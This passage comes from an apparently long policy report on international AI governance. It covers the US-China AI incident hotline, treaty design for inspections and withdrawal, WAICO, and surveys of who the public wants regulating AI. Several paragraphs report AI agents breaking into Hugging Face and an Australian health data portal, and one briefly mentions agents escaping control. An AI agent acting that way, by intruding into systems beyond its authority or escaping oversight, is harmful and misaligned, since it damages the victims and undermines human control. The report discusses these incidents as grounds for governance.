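China keeps firm control of AI at home. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require a government security assessment before a company offers the public a service that could influence opinion. Dawn reports that the government has adopted models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in pursuit of what it calls "algorithmic sovereignty". In global governance, China has so far supported discussion, shared technology and common standards but, like the United States, has not offered to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

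### What the United States and China have agreed

In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for their governments to communicate about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump dislikes the word "artificial", while China calls it the China-US AI Dialogue.

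The hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it can't pass on information that the AI developer doesn't have. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese power company instead of Hugging Face in July, China's government would have seen an attack coming from American systems. During the nine days OpenAI needed to trace the real attack to its own agents, American officials could have said they hadn't ordered an attack, but they couldn't have explained what was happening.

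The September agreement left most of the practical questions open. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. Experts interviewed by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, described what the channel would need:

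1. Each country requires its main AI companies to report serious incidents to the government.
2. The two governments agree how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.
3. Technical staff in each country assess the reports and run the channel.
4. Both sides agree how to protect sensitive information.

The threshold is hard to set. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That would keep the number of calls manageable. But it would leave out an agent that escaped and did no damage, even though learning about such a near miss could help the other country avoid something worse.

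Each government would still decide what to tell the other, so neither would give up much sovereignty, but neither could check that the other was reporting everything.

#### Shenzhen, November 2026

Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that Xi called for better coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. China's official summary promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough and noted that the United States hadn't yet published its own summary.

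Bessent reported the most specific result on 20 November, when he said both presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This is broader than the two countries' 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but "major" and "involved" could mean many things. For example, a commander who approved a list of 500 targets in a minute would be involved. Bessent didn't describe any way for either country to check what the other's armed forces did, and his account of the meeting didn't specify what counts as an incident for the hotline.

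Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips, including chips they rent in other countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, had said at a panel discussion that September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

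The talks may still be worth having. In 2026 the two governments agreed that they should warn each other about accidents, which is easier to build on than no contact at all. But they have agreed only to exchange information, and supervision would also require them to let someone check it.

### Countries that only buy AI

Australia said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA. Australia has clear legal authority over the portal but none over the California company that ran the agent, which is under United States authority. The American and Australian appeals to sovereignty therefore concern the same incident, and fully respecting both would leave Australia to deal with the damage from accidents it can't prevent.

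The United Nations panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. They depend on systems they "cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt" to local needs. Such a government can still ban a product, but if its hospitals and tax office already rely on it, the ban may do more immediate harm than the risk it was meant to remove.

#### An off-switch for Barbados

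Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants her country to buy an AI system only if it comes with an off-switch that Barbados controls. Suppose a hospital in Barbados uses a foreign model to schedule operations. A local off-switch would let the hospital disconnect the model if it started making dangerous mistakes. The hospital would also need another way to schedule operations, or nobody would dare to use the switch.

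A switch like this protects against a faulty system inside the country, but it can't stop the same model from attacking Barbados from a server abroad. It also doesn't help if the supplier or its government cuts off the hospital's access, as the United States did to users of Anthropic's model.

Downloadable models solve that last problem. The panel points out that their developers can't withdraw access and that sensitive data can stay in the country. But a country that chooses a downloadable model takes on the job of overseeing it, often without the staff to do so.

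Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a large supplier could decline to sell there. Mottley's condition would be harder to refuse if many small countries put it in a shared purchasing contract. They would not need a treaty or American consent, but they would all have to be willing to turn down a supplier that rejected the condition.

#### A seat for every country

"Every nation needs a seat at the table," Guterres said at the Shanghai conference where Xi announced WAICO, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But it is hard for that many countries to reach a decision, as Annalena Baerbock conceded when, as president of the General Assembly, she described agreement among the UN's 193 members as almost impossible. If each member independently had a 99 percent chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all would accept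 it would be only about 14 percent. Majority votes avoid this problem, but the General Assembly can't use them to bind outvoted countries.

Countries without developers also differ in what they want from a seat. The Finnish and Norwegian call is for control over dangerous models, whereas WAICO mostly offers access to useful ones. At WAICO's first summit, an Iranian official asked for fair and affordable access to computing power and models, and warned that technological restrictions widen the gap between countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Stricter inspection wouldn't meet that request, and could work against it if inspectors recommended keeping a powerful model away from countries that couldn't secure it.

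A country can want to take part in more than one international arrangement. Kenya, for example, signed the WAICO agreement and also belongs to the network of public institutes that test models with Britain and the United States.

A government's seat on an international body doesn't necessarily give its people a voice. The UN's July commission on AI drew criticism for leaving out civil society and academia. WAICO has the same gap, since its agreement creates only the Council and a secretariat, although the Council can set up other bodies. Patients, workers and researchers in an authoritarian country may have little say over their own government's position or a foreign company's product. The certification scheme proposed by Trager and colleagues would put civil society groups on the board, but this helps only if those groups can see the evidence and disagree in public.

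### Consent and limited delegation

International law has several ways to combine national sovereignty with outside supervision. Each makes an agreement easier for states to sign but reduces the supervisor's power.

The basic way to reconcile national sovereignty with shared oversight is consent. A country that ratifies a treaty uses its sovereignty to accept inspectors. But the country most in need of inspection can refuse. If every country except the United States ratified a treaty, it would cover only a quarter of the computing power counted in the UN panel's estimate.

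Governments can also delegate some powers and keep the rest. For example, a country could let international inspectors test every frontier model but keep the power to stop a release. It would then never have to obey an order from abroad. But if inspectors found a dangerous ability and the government took a month to respond, the company could release the model in the meantime.

A treaty could reduce this risk by automatically delaying a model's release for 30 days after a bad test result, unless the government publicly lifted the delay and gave its reasons. The government would keep the final decision, but it couldn't let a dangerous model through by doing nothing.

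### Secrets and military exemptions

Inspectors don't have to see everything. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, a country can cover equipment unrelated to chemical weapons during an inspection. For AI, inspectors could check hashes and repeat parts of a training run in a secure building. If the security works, this would address much of Trump's concern about opening up to inspectors.

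An operator could also use hidden areas to cheat. In the earlier example of a data centre with 29,000 chips, keeping inspectors away from a fifth of them would leave 5,800 chips that could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, twice the compute at which the EU's stricter rules normally begin. The right to protect secrets should therefore cover what is on the chips, but inspectors should still count every chip and account for its time.

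Security exemptions go further and keep inspectors out of a whole field. The Council of Europe's convention excludes national defence, and WAICO covers only civilian AI. Governments would probably reject an agreement that opened their military laboratories, but the same chips can train both civilian and military models. If a government can exempt a data centre just by calling it military, compliance with the limit on training is voluntary.

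An agreement could instead cap the number of exempt chips. On the same assumptions, 2,900 of these chips could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Inspectors would need to know only how many chips were exempt. A rival could still learn something about military capacity from that number, and a cap low enough to be safe might be too low for the armed forces to accept.

These exemptions fit badly with what the United States and China have agreed so far. Their clearest promises concern nuclear weapons and military operations, the activities inspectors would have the most trouble observing.

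### Leaving an agreement

A government may accept limits on AI more readily if it knows how they could end. Finke examines how this could work in an imagined agreement in which China and the members of NATO cap the compute used for training. Finke reviewed earlier treaties on weapons, climate and the ozone layer and found that none specified what would have to happen for the whole treaty to end. They mostly dealt with individual members leaving early.

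Finke believes a legal right to withdraw matters more for AI because a government's opinion of the risks and benefits could change quickly. A government that feels trapped may also cheat, while one that withdraws legally at least gives the other members warning.

| Way out | What a government keeps | What the agreement loses |
|---|---|---|
| None | Very little, since leaving normally needs every member's consent | Members that refuse to join without an exit |
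| Withdrawal after notice | Its own decision about when to leave | Certainty that the limits will last |
| Expiry on a fixed date | A fresh decision at each renewal | Restraint near the end, as developers prepare to expand |
| Approval by an expert council | A say in who sits on the council | Support from governments that disagree with the experts |

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country may sometimes leave a treaty that has no exit clause after a fundamental change that nobody foresaw. Finke suggests that such a change could occur if a country outside an AI agreement got a realistic chance to build more advanced AI than the members. Other members could dispute whether this had happened, and inspectors could not settle the dispute.

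#### How much notice to give

Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, based on how fast an outsider could catch up. A country outside the agreement might obtain enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and start building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. A member that gave notice when construction began would therefore be free of the limit by the time the outsider could start training.

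That notice period is fairly short. In a study of 86 international agreements that Finke cites, only 28 percent of the notice periods were shorter. WAICO requires at least a year's notice, but leaving would free its members from few obligations.

A short notice period protects a departing country more than it protects the remaining members. A member with 29,000 chips could prepare its code and data during the four-month notice period, then begin a 100-day training run the day the limit stopped applying. It would have a new model a little over seven months after giving notice, and the other members would have that long to persuade it to stay, impose sanctions or leave too.

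Some treaties require a departing country to explain which extraordinary events made it leave. This makes leaving more embarrassing but doesn't prevent it. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty under such a clause in 2002, and some governments still dispute whether North Korea's departure from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was valid.

#### Expiry dates

An expiry date is simple to check and lets governments try an agreement without committing to it forever. It also gives opponents a date to organise around. If each renewal had a 90 percent chance of success, an agreement with two-year terms would need four renewals to last ten years and would have about a 66 percent chance of doing so. With five-year terms, it would need one renewal and have a 90 percent chance.

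Developers could use the last months of an agreement to buy chips and prepare large training runs. The agreement might then need tighter limits towards the end, just when members were losing interest in enforcing them.

Finke's preferred design combines several of these devices. Members would fix a period for the limits and set up a new organisation at the start. By the end of that period, the organisation would specify what has to be true before AI development can safely expand. Members could leave earlier only in extraordinary circumstances. The fixed period would give researchers time to develop better tests than exist now, but the organisation's decision would be worth a great deal of money, and developers would have years to lobby the organisation.

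The exit clause is probably the least damaging of these concessions, because it doesn't weaken inspection until a country uses it, while a military exemption weakens inspection every day. If the right to leave on four months' notice persuaded the United States and China to join, inspectors could reach 90 percent of the computing power in the UN panel's estimate for as long as both stayed. Under a permanent treaty that both refused to sign, inspectors could initially reach only 10 percent.

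## What the public and experts say about who should oversee AI

A government that gives an international body authority over its AI developers has to defend that decision to its voters. Surveys can give some idea of whether voters would accept it, but not of whether the body would catch a dangerous model, which depends on what its inspectors can see and do.

Most studies of public opinion on AI cover its risks and benefits in general, as Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) point out in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. Fewer cover who should make the rules, and people's answers to that question depend a great deal on which options the survey offers.

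### Trust in the EU, the United States and China

In 2025, Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted the EU, the United States, China and their own country to regulate AI effectively. According to IT-Online, it surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between 8 January and 26 April, and 3,605 and 5,023 adults in two further surveys in the United States. Pew put the same questions to 13,696 adults in a different set of 12 countries between February and May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. The table gives the median share who trusted each regulator, from Pew Research Center (2025) and its *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026).

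| Regulator | 25 countries, 2025 | 12 countries, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 35% |
| China | 27% | 43% |

The 19-point drop in the EU's median between 2025 and 2026 does not measure a change in opinion over the year, because the two surveys covered different countries. Nine of the countries surveyed in 2025 were EU members, while none of those surveyed in 2026 were. Most of the 2026 countries were middle-income, and people in such countries tend to see China more favourably. The medians are also not weighted by population, so India counts no more than Greece.

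People mostly preferred their own government. In 2025, a median of 55 percent trusted their own country to regulate AI, with the highest figure in India and the lowest in Greece (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*). In 2026, about eight in ten people in Pakistan and Bangladesh trusted their own country, but four in ten or fewer did in Chile, Colombia and Peru.

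These answers partly measure how much people like a government. Among Peruvians with a positive view of China, 57 percent trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26 percent of those with a negative view. In the United States in 2025, 54 percent of Republicans and Republican-leaning people trusted their own government on AI, but 36 percent of Democrats and Democratic-leaning people did.

Distrust of the United States is a problem for OpenAI's proposal of a US-led body. In 2025, a median of 48 percent of people had little or no trust in the United States to regulate AI, and 60 percent had little or no trust in China, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). But people in Indonesia, South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria were more likely to trust China than the United States to regulate AI, according to The National (2025). Indonesia, South Africa and Kenya have signed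 the agreement for WAICO, China's own organisation.

Pew didn't ask about the UN or a new international agency. The closest option on its list was the EU, which in 2025 was nearly as popular outside its borders as inside, with a median of 54 percent in the nine member states surveyed and 48 percent elsewhere.

### National, international and industry rules

The University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that helped pay for the research, asked more directly who should regulate AI. Their online survey reached 48,340 people in 47 countries, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Australia Lags in Trust of AI Despite Growing Use*, between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Respondents said whether they agreed that AI systems "should be regulated by" each of five possible regulators. University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) gives these results:

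| Possible regulator | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| International law and regulation | 76% | 9% |
| Industry, government and regulators together | 71% | 12% |
| The government or existing regulators | 69% | 14% |
| Industry that uses or develops AI | 65% | 18% |
| A dedicated, independent AI regulator | 64% | 15% |

International rules had the most support overall, and a majority backed them in all 47 countries, ranging from 60 to 86 percent. But respondents could agree with as many options as they liked. The five figures add up to 345 percent, so the average person agreed with about three and a half options. Since 76 percent supported international law and 65 percent supported regulation by the industry itself, at least 41 percent must have supported both. Supporting both is different from wanting governments to take oversight away from developers.

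"International law" is also vague. It could mean a treaty that each country enforces at home, like the Council of Europe's convention, or one that gives foreign inspectors the right to enter a data centre. Someone could easily support the first and oppose the second.

Overall, 83 percent of respondents weren't aware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country. In the Czech Republic only 5 percent were aware of one, although the EU had adopted the AI Act in 2024. People who don't know what national regulators already do can't easily judge whether an international body would do it better.

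More people had confidence in big technology companies than in their own government to develop and use AI in the public's interest. In advanced economies, 64 percent had at least moderate confidence in the companies and 58 percent in their government. In emerging economies, the figures were 84 and 65 percent. People who trust a company to build AI may not trust it to check its own work, but the results don't suggest that people everywhere would rather have governments in charge.

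### When people have to choose

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Participants chose between proposals whose features varied at random, so they could not agree with everything, as people easily can in a survey.

Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, and chose the one they preferred from each pair. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, was written by either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. These features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one affected the choice.

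Safety mattered most to people, who were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. Government authorship and international scope each raised that likelihood by only about 3 points. International proposals were therefore chosen about 51.5 percent of the time, compared with about 48.5 percent for national ones.

People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain favoured international rules, but people in the two countries with most of the computing power did not. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference.

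Across the seven countries, people favoured international rules more strongly for warfare than for work or policing. Governments, however, have tended to leave defence out of international arrangements, including the Council of Europe's convention and WAICO.

The three-point effect is small. Respondents chose the proposal that came first on the screen 55.8 percent of the time, so position mattered almost four times as much as whether a proposal was international. International proposals came first as often as national ones, so this didn't bias the comparison. But the effect of position suggests that many people didn't have firm views or weren't reading closely. About 39 percent failed a fairly demanding attention check, although the results were similar among those who passed.

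Lundgren and Tallberg also asked respondents whether their countries should work with others on global problems even if this reduced national sovereignty. Those who disagreed showed essentially no preference for international rules on AI, so a campaign against foreign inspectors could appeal to them.

The experiment did not vary whether a rival country would accept the same rules, which could change the result a lot. Suppose half of the American respondents assumed that China would join and chose the international proposal 60 percent of the time, while the other half assumed that China would refuse and chose it 40 percent of the time. The average would be 50 percent, and Americans would appear indifferent to whether oversight was international. Researchers could measure how much China's participation matters by telling a random half of respondents that China had agreed to inspections and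 the other half that it had refused, then comparing support between the two groups.

### American opinion after the 2026 incidents

In a poll released on 30 September 2026, 86 percent of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Sada El-Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that 74 percent in the same poll had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. The White House Accord, which lets companies choose their own auditors, would probably not satisfy many of these people.

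Other pollsters asked about the US government. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74 percent of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris survey wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports on an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control. But 67 percent disapproved of how President Trump was handling the issue. None of these results shows that Americans would accept an international supervisor, because someone can want a strong American agency in order to keep foreigners out of AI oversight.

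People wanted oversight of AI before the Hugging Face attack. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* describes a spring 2024 survey in which majorities in all 11 countries favoured an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI. Support ranged from around 60 percent in Italy and South Korea to more than 80 percent in Britain. To measure how the attack affected public support, a pollster would need to have asked the same question in the same country before and after it.

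### How the question changes the answer

Two polls published in September 2026 show how much support for pausing AI development depends on the other options offered. Public First, polling for Politico, asked adults in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany to choose between pausing development to reduce the risks and continuing it for further benefits. Between 45 and 51 percent in each country chose a pause, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. When Quinnipiac also offered Americans the option of slowing development, 47 percent chose that and 30 percent chose a pause.

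Polls also differ on how important Americans think it is to compete with China. In Quinnipiac's poll, 69 percent said it was important, while slightly fewer than half in the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important. The AP-NORC figure may be lower partly because it leaves out people who thought it only somewhat important.

People's answers also change when they know a policy's downsides. In the 2024 survey of 11 countries, demand for strict regulation of workplace AI fell sharply if the technology created new jobs as well as destroying existing ones. Public First asked about a different downside, and majorities in several countries said they would accept falling behind other countries in AI if this made development safer.

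Quinnipiac found that 81 percent of Americans put safety ahead of leading the race in innovation. Since 69 percent also wanted to keep competing with China, at least half of the respondents held both views. They might accept an agreement that slowed both countries equally, but probably not one that slowed only American companies. To measure support for an international inspectorate, pollsters would also have to mention drawbacks such as foreign officials visiting American laboratories and the risk that they would take secrets home.

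A citizens' assembly could help where people know little about AI oversight or haven't considered the drawbacks of each option. A group chosen to resemble the population would hear from experts, question them and discuss the options before answering. Its conclusions would show what people might think after learning about the subject. That could be quite different from what voters think now, so a government that relied on an assembly would still have to persuade everyone who hadn't attended.

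### What experts expect

In an older comparison, experts trusted international institutions more than the US public did. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports how much machine-learning researchers trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public interest, on a scale of 0 (no trust), 1 ("not too much trust"), 2 ("a fair amount") and 3 (a great deal). The researchers gave the UN an average of 1.74, while the US public gave it 1.06 in a separate survey with slightly different questions.

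Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, consulted 29 European policymakers, academics and other experts over two rounds in mid-2024. They asked how desirable and how likely it was that treaties or international bodies would provide "robust instruments of global AI governance" by the end of the decade. Of those who answered, 86 percent considered this desirable, but only 28 percent thought it likely.

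The 28 percent was only six of 22 people, and they weren't a random sample, since most of the 203 people invited didn't take part. Even with a random sample of that size, the true figure among European experts could be anywhere from about 13 to 48 percent. The panel also had very few industry members, which may help explain why 80 percent of its second-round answers opposed continued EU reliance on self-regulation by companies.

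The experts had more faith in technical standards bodies and international agreements than in the UN, which they doubted was fast or effective enough. They disagreed about whether international cooperation should focus on the safety of frontier models. They liked the idea of giving citizens more say, and some suggested citizens' assemblies on national and local plans for AI. They thought public participation would be hardest to organise globally, where it might need a new intergovernmental organisation.

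Some developers share these doubts about feasibility. At the 2026 World Economic Forum, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible, according to Finke. They know the technology well but are less expert in what governments will sign, and their companies would be affected by any agreement.

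Finke suggests surveying AI experts in the United States and China about which risks they take seriously and which methods could address them. The answers would probably conflict at first, but negotiators could start with any risks that experts in both countries wanted to control.
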